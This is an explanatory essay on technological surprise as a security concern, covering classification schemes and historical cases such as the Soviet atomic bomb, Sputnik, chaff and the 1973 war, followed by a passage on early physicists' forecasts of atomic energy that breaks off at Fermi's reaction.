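# Technological surprise as a security concern, and why advances such as AI are mistaken for distant possibilities

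## What is technological surprise, and what kinds are there?

In 1941 German troops in North Africa turned their 88 mm anti-aircraft gun on British tanks, which were unprepared for it (Kott, 2018). The blog post *Desired organizational characteristics* (2021) cites the strategy scholar Michael Handel's finding that the British did not know the gun was being used this way for several months.

Writers on defence call this technological surprise. The term covers any technology whose existence, timing, use or spread upsets planners' assumptions. In North Africa the surprise was how the anti-aircraft gun was used, since the gun itself was not new.

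The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study of the US Army's research programmes, treats surprise as a mismatch between what people expect and what they experience, and traces those expectations to an institution's own norms and habits. Armies plan projects and budgets several years ahead and like to repeat processes that work. According to the study, the more firmly an organisation holds to that predictability, the harder a surprise hits it.

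Technology can also fall short of expectations. Cameron Tracy of the University of California, Berkeley, examined the first combat use of four Russian weapons in Ukraine (two hypersonic missiles, a ballistic missile and a glide bomb) and found that each performed differently than expected, sometimes better and sometimes worse. In *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* (2026), Tracy also counts weapons that disappoint or never appear as technological surprises. His example of the latter is the directed-energy weapons that American planners wanted for missile defence in the 1980s, many of which nobody had yet built even in a laboratory. A warning of a capability or danger that does not arrive, or that turns out much smaller than claimed, is a false alarm.

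### How it differs from surprise attack

Most people associate the phrase "strategic surprise" with Pearl Harbor or the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those were surprise attacks, in which the victim misjudged whether, when or where an enemy would strike. The attacker may need no new technology. When Hamas raided Israel on 7 October 2023, its roughly 4,000 fighters used rockets, trucks, bulldozers, motorcycles, powered paragliders and drones. According to Wirtz (2024), in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, Israeli officers had seen signs of the training and planning but dismissed them because they thought Hamas incapable of anything so ambitious. Handel had described this pattern decades earlier as a paradox of risk, in which a more reckless-looking attack becomes safer for the attacker because the victim is less likely to believe in it.

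Efraim Kam and Barton Whaley, two scholars of surprise attack, both classify new technology as part of how the enemy strikes, a category separate from others such as time and place. Finkel builds on their lists in *On Flexibility* (2011), a book on how armies cope with new weapons and doctrines. He argues that an analyst has to judge the enemy's intentions to foresee an attack, but mostly its capabilities to foresee a technological surprise. What the enemy is able to do is a matter of fact even if it has not decided what it will do.

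Kam further divides technological surprise into two kinds. In the first, the victim does not know that an innovation exists, as with the torpedo Japan used at Pearl Harbor. In the second, the victim knows about the device but misjudges its effect. Israel's army knew about the Sagger, a guided anti-tank missile, before the 1973 war, but was still surprised by how the Egyptians used it.

As the Pearl Harbor torpedo shows, a single attack can involve both kinds of surprise. The Soviet missiles that the United States discovered in Cuba in 1962 are a borderline case, because the technology was known but Washington misjudged what Moscow would dare to do with it.

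### Handel's account

Handel, who taught at the US Naval War College and helped found the academic study of intelligence, published *Technological Surprise in War* in 1987, and later writers still start from it. The book opens with a remark that inventors know what they could invent if someone told them what was wanted, and that soldiers would ask for it if they knew how much science could do for them. On this view, an army can be surprised by technology that its own country's scientists could have described to it.

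Chaff is a cloud of metal strips that an aircraft drops to confuse enemy radar. In the Second World War, German scientists understood the principle, and the Germans had even tested a weapon of this kind, but they stopped the programme for fear that the British would learn of it and find a way to counter it. The British developed chaff anyway and used it against German radar. Handel, whom the National Academies committee quotes, called the German decision an "ostrich-like irrational policy" and blamed it for the loss of the defensive battle over the Reich.

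Handel concluded from the case that, because science works the same way everywhere, more than one side will develop any important weapon that can be developed, and at about the same time. A prudent planner therefore assumes that the enemy knows as much as he does. This assumption is easy to confuse with mirror-imaging, the error of assuming that a rival reasons and chooses as one would oneself, but it concerns what the rival knows. The Germans and the British knew much the same physics and made opposite choices about it.

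Handel's rule is too strong as a forecast. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017), a thesis for the US Air Force's school of strategy, compares how long leads in early-warning radar, the atomic bomb and stealth aircraft lasted. The radar lead and the American monopoly on the bomb were both short, which fits Handel's rule well enough, but the lead in stealth lasted much longer. Brow examines four possible reasons: the political rivalry, each side's scientific and industrial resources, secrecy, and how well a country builds the invention into a working military system. The rule is still useful as advice about which mistake is safer to make, though a planner who follows it everywhere will pay for many precautions against weapons the enemy does not have.

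Deception complicates the judgement further. Handel distinguished two ways of deceiving an enemy about capabilities. A state can cause surprise by hiding its strength, as the Soviet Union did before 1941 and Israel did before 1967. It can also cause false alarms by faking strength, as Hitler and Mussolini did in the 1930s and the Soviet Union did with its bombers in the Cold War.

Kott divides a technological surprise into a cause, usually a new weapon; an effect, the victim's handicap and losses; and the countermeasures by which the victim recovers. How much the surprise achieves depends on what the attacker does before the victim adopts countermeasures. When the Germans first released poison gas in the First World War, they had not prepared to exploit the opening, and the effect stayed local, Mark Cancian wrote in War on the Rocks in 2018. He concluded that technological surprises do not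 by themselves bring victory in wars between great powers.

### Four types from the Defense Warning Office

The most widely used classification comes from the Defense Warning Office, a branch of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. The National Academies printed it in a 2009 symposium report, and the 2026 committee adopted it again, using old examples to avoid discussing anything sensitive.

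A major breakthrough in science or engineering is the rarest type. The committee's example is stealth. In the 1970s the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a highly classified programme to build an aircraft that Soviet radar could not detect. The result, the F-117, flew in the Gulf War of 1991. The committee adds in a footnote that the programme drew on pioneering work by a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev. Stealth is an awkward example of a breakthrough, because some of the theory came from the side the aircraft was meant to surprise, and much of the surprise must have come from secrecy.

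One type of technological surprise is the revelation of progress that someone else has made in secret. The technology need not be new, as long as others did not expect that party to have it. The committee's example is Enigma, the German cipher machine, whose messages the British read with the help of an electromechanical device called the Bombe. This is an odd example of revelation, because the British took care that the Germans should not guess and kept the Bombe secret until the mid-1970s. States do sometimes reveal their progress on purpose. Brodie's *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons* describes the strong temptation to parade a new weapon to convince a rival of one's capability.

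Another kind of surprise is progress that comes faster than expected. Britain and Germany both had radar in 1940, but Britain's better early-warning system let the Royal Air Force make the most of its few aircraft in the Battle of Britain. Britain's lead would have seemed unlikely at the start of the century. Brow points out that a German, Heinrich Hertz, discovered the reflection of radio waves in the 1880s, and that another, Christian Hülsmeyer, demonstrated a working device in 1904 by detecting a barge on the Rhine. According to the 2009 report, this type of surprise is often helped by technology that one country acquires from another, which lets it skip steps.

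The last type is a new use of existing means, which requires imagination more than technical skill. When Germany invaded France in 1940, it had none of the heavy tanks it later became known for; the first Tiger reached the field in 1942. The French had not planned for the way the Germans grouped their tanks into divisions, with mechanised infantry and aircraft in support, and drove them through weak points in the line. Newer examples in the 2009 report are the airliners used in the 11 September attacks and the improvised bombs of the Iraq war. The 88 mm gun is also an example of this type.

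The classification is meant to show where money helps. The 2026 committee thinks research spending suits two of the types, the breakthrough and the unexpectedly fast advance. More laboratories will do little to uncover a rival's secrets, and they will not by themselves lead anyone to foresee an airliner being used as a missile. Participants in a follow-up symposium that the National Academies reported on in 2010 widened the idea beyond technology to include any action by an adversary that looks surprising by "Western norms" but that someone who knew the adversary's culture might have predicted.

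### The Hoover Institution's life-cycle view

All four types involve a rival, but a framework published in May 2026 by the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford, does not require one. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) call a technological surprise strategic when it unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions and alters a whole strategic domain, forcing a major change of policy. Such a surprise can come at any point in a technology's life, and their categories follow that life from discovery onwards.

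| Where the surprise arises | An example that Langan Riekhof and Lin give | Nearest Defense Warning Office type |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Penicillin, discovered in 1928 and in wide medical use in the 1940s | Breakthrough |
| Timing | The first Soviet atomic bomb, in 1949, years ahead of US estimates | Faster progress than expected |
| Application | Hobby drones that soldiers in Ukraine use to direct artillery and drop grenades | New use of existing means |
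| Diffusion | Facebook, which grew in a decade from a college network into a worldwide source of news | None |
| Later effects | Asbestos, useful in industry until doctors linked it to cancer | None |
| Compounding effects | The internet, which reached ordinary people only through personal computers and smartphones | None |

No enemy planned the last three, and the harm from asbestos involved no hostile intent. Langan Riekhof and Lin say that some disruptions may occur without direct human involvement. Secret progress, however, has no row of its own. They think that a technology's existence is less likely to surprise anyone now that so much research is open, and that papers, patents and commercial activity give ample early notice. That is reasonable for drones and social networks, but less so for technology that a state or company builds in secret.

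Langan Riekhof and Lin count a surprise as strategic if it warrants a major response. Policymakers' reactions therefore help to decide what was strategic, a weakness the two partly concede when they call this a "somewhat discretionary decision". The satellite Sputnik, for instance, set off an enormous competition, although *"Sputnik-like" Events* (Lehman, 2016) describes it as "primarily a technology demonstration". A slow disaster that governments ignored would be hard to count as strategic, however much damage it did. The older definition depends only on whether the planners' assumptions failed, so it avoids this problem, but it cannot separate a nuisance from a catastrophe.

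The more important addition is that, for Langan Riekhof and Lin, the person surprised must be a decision maker responsible for policy on the matter, whether or not scientists are surprised. They give the example of the Chinese AI model DeepSeek-R1, which shocked US policymakers in 2025 but not most AI researchers. Chaff is an older example. The German specialists who had tested it can hardly have been surprised when British aircraft dropped it, but the air defences that relied on radar had no countermeasure ready.

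Whether an event is a surprise can therefore differ from one person to another and change over time. The same event can surprise a minister but not a laboratory, or surprise the laboratory months before it surprises the minister. When someone claims that nobody saw a technology coming, it helps to ask who was in a position to see it and whether any of them spoke to the minister.

### The vocabulary of warning

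Laboratory findings that point to a danger ought to reach ministers as a warning, meaning a judgement that the danger is coming, given to someone able to act on it. A paper in a physics journal is evidence, and it becomes a warning only when someone draws that conclusion from it and tells a person with authority.

Analysts call evidence that points to a coming event the signal, and the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it the noise. In technology the two can look alike at first. The 1982 discovery of prions, infectious agents that contain neither DNA nor RNA, contradicted what most biologists believed, but it eventually forced changes in food and blood safety. Cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion could take place under ordinary conditions, also contradicted what most physicists believed, and it came to nothing. Rejecting every claim that contradicted expert opinion would have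 meant dismissing prions along with cold fusion.

Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the event. The National Academies committee compares good monitoring to a smoke alarm, which gives people time to react before the full force of the shock. Organizations that move slowly need more lead time. An army that fixes its budgets several years ahead may be able to do little more than improvise with one year's notice. But decision makers tend to set aside warnings that come too early, which Langan Riekhof and Lin list among the reasons people are surprised despite being warned.

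Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, so the models it covers change from year to year. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, such as a series of hacking exercises scored by how many the model completes. Evaluations give signals about whether a capability exists yet and how fast it is growing, but they reveal much less about what uses people will find for it or how widely it will spread. Langan Riekhof and Lin suspect that unplanned uses and long-term effects may be a greater risk from now on than the advances themselves.

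## What was known before the best-known surprises?

Before each of five well-known technological surprises, someone on the surprised side had part of the evidence. The cases differ in who had it, how that person's superiors interpreted it, and how wrong the superiors were.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb, 1949

On 6 July 1948 Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of the CIA, sent President Truman a memorandum titled *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. Hillenkoetter thought it "remotely possible" that the Soviets would complete a bomb by mid-1950 and considered mid-1953 the most probable date. He admitted that his analysts could not determine the exact status of the project and were extrapolating from American, British and Canadian experience.

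The Soviets tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, about ten months before the earliest date Hillenkoetter had thought remotely possible and nearly four years before the one he had thought most probable. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that the test came at least five years earlier than intelligence estimates had anticipated, citing Hillenkoetter's memorandum as an example, but that figure contradicts the memorandum's dates.

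The other forecasts on record do not support it either. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, by the CIA historian Donald Steury (2005), traces them from 1946 to the week of the test. The latest date it quotes is 1956, which analysts gave for a stockpile of bombs.

| Forecast | Earliest date for a first bomb | Most probable date | How far the test beat the earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 | 4 months or more |
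| US, June 1947 | January 1950 | None given | 4 months |
| US, December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 | 16 months or more |
| US, July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 | 10 months |
| Britain, July 1948 | January 1951 (the only date given) | None given | 16 months |
| US, July 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 | 10 months |

The American forecasts became more precise over these years but no more accurate. The analysts were mostly physicists and engineers, many from the wartime bomb project, who had hoped to follow Soviet progress through published papers. Soviet secrecy soon ended that hope, so they turned to the supply of uranium, which they thought they could measure.

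The United States had a near-monopoly of rich uranium ore, containing 50 per cent uranium or more, while Soviet ore often contained 1 or 2 per cent. Washington and London had also taken control of the deposits elsewhere and restricted exports of processing equipment. The analysts concluded that the shortage of rich ore would hold the Soviets back, however much help they had from captured German scientists or spies.

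In June 1947 the analysts worked out a worst case for when the Soviets could have a bomb. They thought the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor, and they assumed progress from then on at the American pace. The first American reactor had started in December 1942, and the first American bomb exploded thirty-one months later, in July 1945. The same interval from June 1947 ends in January 1950, the date the analysts gave as the absolute lower limit. They had the pace about right, since the first Soviet bomb exploded thirty-two months after the first Soviet reactor started. But that reactor had started in December 1946, earlier than they assumed, which is the main reason the bomb came in August 1949, four months before their worst-case date. Six months after making this estimate, the analysts abandoned it and called a Soviet bomb before 1951 almost impossible.

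They also had evidence that the uranium figure was wrong. Very pure calcium can separate uranium metal from its ore. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant had begun making 500 kg of this calcium a day. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Shipping papers from July 1947 showed three rail cars of the calcium going to a uranium factory near Moscow. The CIA calculated that this much calcium could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

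The analysts' June 1947 report interpreted the calcium as a sign of two large Soviet reactors for making plutonium, the explosive in one type of bomb. But it then dismissed the idea because it estimated that the Soviets had only 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground, too little for such a project. The calcium evidence conflicted with the uranium estimate, and the analysts trusted the estimate, which came from prewar geological surveys. By 1946, the Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals for which the West had no direct evidence.

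Steury finds the neglect of the calcium evidence incredible in retrospect. His account relies largely on Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist who had pursued that evidence himself and blamed his colleagues' hubris. The papers behind Lowenhaupt's account are not available, but the June 1947 report independently shows that the analysts had considered the calcium evidence and discounted it.

Better evidence in 1949 also did not change the predicted date of the first Soviet bomb. R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department, who wrote a covering note to the estimate of 1 July 1949, considered it the first estimate based on solid intelligence. The CIA and its partner agencies had proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, which some reactors need, and signs that the Soviets had finished a plant for extracting plutonium. Arneson suggested that the plant might be idle, since the Americans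 had built theirs before they had any plutonium to extract. The agencies had not heard even a rumour of Soviet graphite pure enough for the other main type of reactor. But the Soviets were already running a graphite reactor, which made the plutonium for the bomb they tested eight weeks after the estimate.

The United States had a good system for detecting a Soviet atomic test after it happened. On 3 September 1949 an Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris on its filters. According to Burr (2009), who edited the declassified papers on the test, this was the system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. The CIA's estimates office kept its earlier forecast while the Air Force and its scientists were confirming the result. On 20 September, three weeks after the explosion and three days before Truman announced it,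 the office issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

In October Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that his agency had made an "error of a few months". Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Each was right about one of the two dates. But a military planner in 1948 would surely have paid more attention to the date labelled most probable than to the one labelled remotely possible.

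Spying explains some of the gap. Burr estimates that spies in the American project saved the Soviets a year or two, though the CIA's analysts still believed in 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from them. Without the spies, the test might have come in 1950 or 1951, still well before mid-1953. Willard Machle, who ran scientific intelligence at the CIA, blamed reasoning from geology for an "almost total failure". Steury adds that the subject got little attention, as none of the roughly 80 estimates the office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

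### Sputnik, 1957

The Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit on 4 October 1957. Less than two weeks later, the United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) reported that many people accepted Soviet claims to lead in science, that allies feared a shift in military power, and that American prestige had suffered a severe blow. William Minshall, a congressman from Ohio, accused the CIA of being "asleep at the switch".

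In *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, Ryan and Keeley (2017) use CIA files to argue that Sputnik did not surprise intelligence officials or the administration and was not an intelligence failure. Ryan was a CIA analyst and Keeley worked on the agency's history staff, so they were defending their own institution, but they support their argument with dated warnings.

On 24 September 1954 Richard Bissell, a senior CIA official, advised that a small satellite was almost certainly feasible within three years and that the United States and the Soviet Union were about equally able to launch one. The Soviets launched Sputnik three years and ten days later. In December 1955 a National Intelligence Estimate, the agreed judgement of the American intelligence agencies, projected a simple Soviet satellite for 1958. A month later the CIA's scientific office thought a launch was possible in late 1956 or early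 1957 if Moscow spared no expense. According to the March 1957 estimate, the Soviets could launch a satellite that year and would probably make a major effort to be first.

The Soviet Union had announced in 1955 that it would launch satellites as part of the International Geophysical Year, a programme of joint research that began in July 1957. Asked at a conference whether they would announce the launch date, Soviet delegates replied that American radar would spot the satellite within minutes. CIA analysts took this as a clue that the launch would come from Kapustin Yar, the missile range they knew best, but it came from Tyuratam, a newer range in Kazakhstan.

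The CIA did not know when the Soviets would launch their satellite. On 5 July 1957 its director, Allen Dulles, told the Pentagon that the evidence was too thin even to give a probability for the timing. On 17 July an agency report quoted a Soviet scientist who expected a launch in September or October. On 30 September the CIA circulated another Soviet scientist's remark at a Washington conference that the satellite was still being tested. The Soviets launched it on the last day of the conference.

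James David, a curator at the Smithsonian's air and space museum, gives a harsher account in *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (2020). He writes that the United States missed practically every important Soviet missile breakthrough of the period. Radio intercepts had revealed construction at Tyuratam in 1955, and a U-2 spy plane took excellent photographs of the site on 28 August 1957. From these, analysts judged that the Soviets could already launch from there. But the United States could not track a launch from Tyuratam, because its radar in Turkey covered Kapustin Yar.

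U.S. officials therefore depended on the Soviets for news of Soviet launches. They learned of the first test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, on 21 August, from a Soviet news agency five days later. They learned of the second from a remark by the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to a French politician, and of Sputnik from the public Soviet announcement.

Both accounts can be true because their standards differ. Ryan and Keeley distinguish strategic warning, that something is likely within a certain period, from tactical warning, which gives the day or hour. Washington had good strategic warning and almost no tactical warning. Even the strategic warning was less of a forecast than it looks now. In a 1958 review, the CIA noted that it had estimated what the Soviets could do but "had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite". Herbert Scoville, who ran the agency's scientific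 office, told trainees in 1961 that Sputnik was an example of "where we guessed right, but still did not succeed".

One witness, Eloise Page, who collected scientific intelligence for the CIA, claimed years later that by May 1957 her unit knew the launch would fall between 20 September and 4 October. She said that Colonel Jack White, who headed the missile division in Scoville's office, refused to circulate the forecast because he did not believe anything the Soviets said in public, and that she won a case of champagne from him when the satellite went up.

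Ryan and Keeley found no report naming those months before July, so Page may have remembered the date as earlier than it was. Scoville also recalled no specific reports of a date. But his office sent Page's unit a letter calling the unit's information "essential and indispensable". If her account is even partly right, there was a usable warning, and it was stopped because one officer didn't believe it.

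An earlier warning would probably not have changed what Eisenhower did. In May 1955 his National Security Council adopted a policy paper which stated that the first country to launch a satellite would gain considerable prestige. Nelson Rockefeller, one of his assistants, called it "a race that we cannot afford to lose". But that autumn the administration chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket, which still had two stages in development, over an Army proposal that could have been ready a year sooner.

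Eisenhower did this because he wanted a scientific satellite that would neither expose military technology nor slow the missile programme. He also wanted to establish that any country may fly satellites over another, which would protect the spy satellites he expected to need. Sputnik largely settled that point when it crossed American territory and Washington did not protest.

Eisenhower misjudged the public's reaction. His administration had expected the launch, but the amount of public concern surprised it, according to NASA's note on *Draft Statements on the Soviet Satellite* (1957), which Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supplied to the White House. The CIA had briefed only a few senior members of Congress, probably not including Minshall. When Eisenhower told reporters on 9 October that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions by "one iota", he did not mention the U-2 evidence that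 the Soviets were not far ahead in missiles. In November, Allen Dulles advised him to reveal that American aircraft could photograph Soviet missile sites, and he declined.

Langan Riekhof and Lin attribute the shock of Sputnik to a seemingly backward country reaching space first. That explains the shock in the newspapers and much of Congress, but it doesn't apply to Bissell, who had rated the two countries as equals three years earlier. By Langan Riekhof and Lin's rule about decision makers, the satellite barely qualifies as a strategic surprise. The reaction does qualify, because it pushed the administration into decisions it had not planned, including founding ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

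### "Window", 1943

Window was the British code name for chaff. The British also held it back at first, out of much the same fear that had stopped the German programme.

The method's simplicity explains that fear. A metal strip reflects radio waves best when it is about half a wavelength long. The German radar that guided guns and night fighters used a wavelength of a little over 50 cm, so strips of about 27 cm worked well against it, and a few bundles could fill a radar screen with echoes that looked like aircraft. Any competent radio engineer who picked up a strip could measure it and work out its purpose.

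By the spring of 1942 British scientists had shown that Window worked, and bomber commanders wanted it. Those responsible for defending Britain objected that the Luftwaffe would copy it and blind British radar. Churchill approved its use only in the summer of 1943, and bombers first dropped it over Hamburg on the night of 24 July. The Royal Air Force lost 12 of 791 aircraft, or 1.5 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent on earlier raids on the city. On those figures, Window saved roughly 35 bombers that night.

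The British mistake was to protect a secret that the Germans already had. It is uncertain how much harm the delay did, because in 1942 the British bomber force was smaller and the Luftwaffe was better able to strike back. The German mistake was larger, because the leadership's restrictions also covered research that might have produced a countermeasure. Within months of Hamburg the Germans had new night-fighting tactics and a new airborne radar at a longer wavelength, which suggests that they could have had both earlier. The National Academies committee treats chaff separately from its four types of technological surprise, as a case of inflicting a surprise to reduce the risk of suffering one.

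### The missiles of October 1973

In the case of Window, the surprised side knew about the device and refused to prepare for it. Israel also knew about the missiles that hurt it in 1973, and it did prepare for them, but it underestimated the danger. Langan Riekhof and Lin rightly list the war as a surprise attack, since Egypt and Syria struck on 6 October before Israel had called up its reserves. The performance of the Arab armies' Soviet weapons was a separate surprise.

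A soldier steers the Sagger anti-tank missile with a joystick, through a wire that unreels behind it for up to 3 km. He has to stay still and watch the missile until it reaches the target, so shelling or machine-gun fire can spoil his aim. The Israelis knew about the missile before the 1973 war. But their tank crews had won in 1967 by charging fast, and the army had since spent its money on tanks at the expense of the infantry and artillery that could have suppressed the missile operators. Egyptian infantry crossed the Suez Canal with many Saggers and with shoulder-fired rockets for shorter ranges, then waited. Israel's main counterattack in Sinai, on 8 October, failed with heavy losses.

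The Israeli air force had even more warning. It had lost aircraft to Soviet missiles along the canal in 1970, and it had rehearsed plans to destroy the batteries. The Soviet Union had shown the newest missile, the SA-6, in a parade in 1967. But the Israelis did not know enough about its guidance signals to jam them. Its launchers were also on tracked vehicles, so they could move between a reconnaissance flight and an attack. On 7 October Israeli aircraft attacked the Syrian batteries, destroyed one and lost six Phantom jets. Israel lost about a hundred aircraft in the war, roughly a quarter of its combat strength.

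Nobody had forecast a date in this case, so the error can't be measured in years. The misjudgement was about how well two known weapons would work together in large numbers, and how poorly Israel's tactics were suited to facing them. Some commentators then went too far the other way and declared the tank obsolete, although later studies of damaged Israeli tanks attributed more of the hits to tank guns and short-range rockets than to the Sagger. Within days, Israeli tank crews had also learned to watch for a Sagger launch and fire at the operator.

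### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons. Over the next few years it enlarged its programme and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines.

Western governments had reason to be suspicious. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. American intelligence suspected a leak, and in 1980 the United States asked the Soviet government for an explanation. The Soviets blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found that plausible. The argument lasted until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then showed that most of the victims had been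 in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He described a network of institutes, work on antibiotic-resistant plague, and plans to deliver germs by missile. British and American officials had believed that Moscow was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but had not known how large or ambitious the programme was. According to later accounts, tens of thousands of people worked in it.

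Much of this rests on the word of defectors, who have reasons to make their knowledge sound important. Pasechnik's account has mostly held up. British and American inspectors who visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 came away more suspicious, and Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the organisation, confirmed its outline after he moved to the United States in 1992. Historians still dispute some of Alibek's more dramatic claims.

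The West misjudged the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program for some fifteen years, largely because it failed to get evidence. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. Mirror-imaging probably contributed. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, partly because its officials thought they had little military use, and it was easy to assume that Soviet generals thought the same.

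### Where each failure lay

A state can fail to obtain the evidence, or draw the wrong conclusion from evidence it has. People with good evidence may set it aside because it conflicts with something they are sure of, and officials may accept a warning but fail to prepare.

Most of the cases involve more than one of these failures, and some of the classifications are debatable. The calcium from Bitterfeld could count as a failure of belief, since the analysts firmly trusted their uranium figures. Analysis fits better, because they compared the two figures and reasoned their way to the wrong one. Colonel White's alleged refusal would add belief to the Sputnik row, but Page's memory is the only source for it. The types of surprise come from the Defense Warning Office.

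| Case | Type of surprise | Size of the error | Main failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 | Faster progress than expected | 10 months against the earliest date, nearly 4 years against the most probable | Analysis | Collection |
| Sputnik, 1957 | Faster progress than expected, for the public only | None on the year; the administration badly underrated the public reaction | Response | Collection |
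| Window, 1943 | Secret progress revealed, though the Germans knew the science | None about the device; German leaders assumed that the British would not use it | Response | Belief |
| Missiles of the 1973 war | New use of existing means | Known weapons, far more damaging than Israel expected | Belief | Analysis |
| Soviet biological weapons, to 1989 | Secret progress revealed | Scale unknown for about 15 years | Collection | Belief |

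## How did experts come to call near technologies remote?

The CIA analysts who misdated the Soviet bomb were estimating how soon a rival would copy something that already existed. Experts have also misjudged technologies that nobody had yet built. Some of them knew the science better than almost anyone, and much of their reasoning was correct.

### Rutherford's "moonshine"

In 1932, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton of Ernest Rutherford's Cambridge laboratory built a machine that fired protons at lithium and split its nuclei in two, and newspapers promised boundless energy. Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, replied in a speech to the British Association for the Advancement of Science on 11 September 1933. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of reactions to the discovery of fission, quotes him as saying that anyone who expected to use atomic energy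 "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine.

The arithmetic supported Rutherford's remark. Each lithium nucleus that split released about 17 million electron volts (the unit physicists use for the energy of single particles), but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. If each proton carries a million electron volts, the machine uses 100 trillion electron volts to release 17 million, a ratio of about six million to one. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) compares this to making antimatter in a particle accelerator to use as fuel, and calls the remark perfectly reasonable in context.

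The public got a blunter version of Rutherford's view. The report in the journal Nature, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), left out his conditions and called hopes of atomic power "the merest moonshine". In New Zealand, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) carried the headline "Ideas prove moonshine". The reporters may not be entirely to blame, because a 1939 biography quotes Rutherford as believing that we are "not likely ever" to control atomic energy on a commercially useful scale. But around 1930 he had told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. Badash and colleagues can't tell whether he meant it seriously.

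Rutherford argued that releasing a nucleus's energy requires bombarding it, and that bombardment means firing charged particles from a machine. Since nearly all of the particles miss, he concluded that the process would always use more energy than it yielded.

The assumption about charged particles was the weak point. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's own laboratory in 1932, has no charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. Rutherford praised it as a research tool in the same speech, and by January 1936 he thought it opened "new possibilities" if someone could produce slow neutrons in quantity with little energy, but he had no reaction that would do this.

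Other eminent physicists were just as doubtful. According to a newspaper headline of December 1934, Einstein had "spiked" the hope of atomic energy. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, said in 1936 that the goal seemed to become more remote as knowledge of nuclear reactions advanced. Robert Millikan, who led the California Institute of Technology, had argued in the late 1920s that only the heaviest elements, less than one per cent of all matter, could release energy by breaking up. Badash and colleagues point out that one per cent of the earth's crust is still a great deal of material. A few disagreed. The Soviet theorist Lev Landau remarked in 1934 that the problem would be solved if anyone found a neutron-triggered reaction that released more neutrons.

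### Szilard's search

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin, read about Rutherford's speech in a London newspaper. In tapes recorded in 1960 and published as Szilard (1968), *Reminiscences*, he recalled that the idea of a chain reaction came to him as he crossed Southampton Row. If an element absorbed one neutron and emitted two, a large enough lump could sustain the reaction. The number of neutrons would double at each step, and after about 80 doublings the reaction would have reached as many atoms as there are in a kilogram of uranium. The machine's inefficiency would no longer matter, because the experimenter would need to supply only the first neutron.

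Szilard had no such element. He suspected beryllium, but only because the published mass of helium was wrong, which made beryllium look unstable. In spring 1934 he applied for a patent that described the chain reaction and named uranium and thorium among the unstable elements, and he later assigned the patent to the Admiralty to keep it secret. He wanted £2,000 to test all 92 elements. Chaim Weizmann, the chemist and Zionist leader, tried to raise the money and failed. The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England.

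By 1938 indium was Szilard's only remaining candidate for a chain reaction, and his experiments ruled it out. He had believed in the chain reaction longer than anyone, but on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. He gave up in the same month that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin made the discovery that made a chain reaction possible. They found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, an element with little more than half its atomic weight. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split into two large pieces and released about 200 million electron volts. In January Szilard cabled London to cancel his letter.

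Badash and colleagues explain that fission surprised physicists because, in four decades of experiments, they had seen nuclei lose only small fragments. Nobody expected a heavy nucleus to break in half. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and thought some of the products were new elements heavier than uranium. They had almost certainly split the uranium without knowing it. Even Hahn and Strassmann called their own result "a drastic step" against all previous experience and said that coincidences might have misled them.

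### Fermi's "remote possibility"

In January 1939 nobody knew whether fission released spare neutrons. Szilard, by then in New York, thought it very likely and wanted physicists to keep the matter from the Germans. He asked Isidor Rabi of Columbia University to tell Fermi, who had also moved to New York, and Fermi answered "Nuts!"

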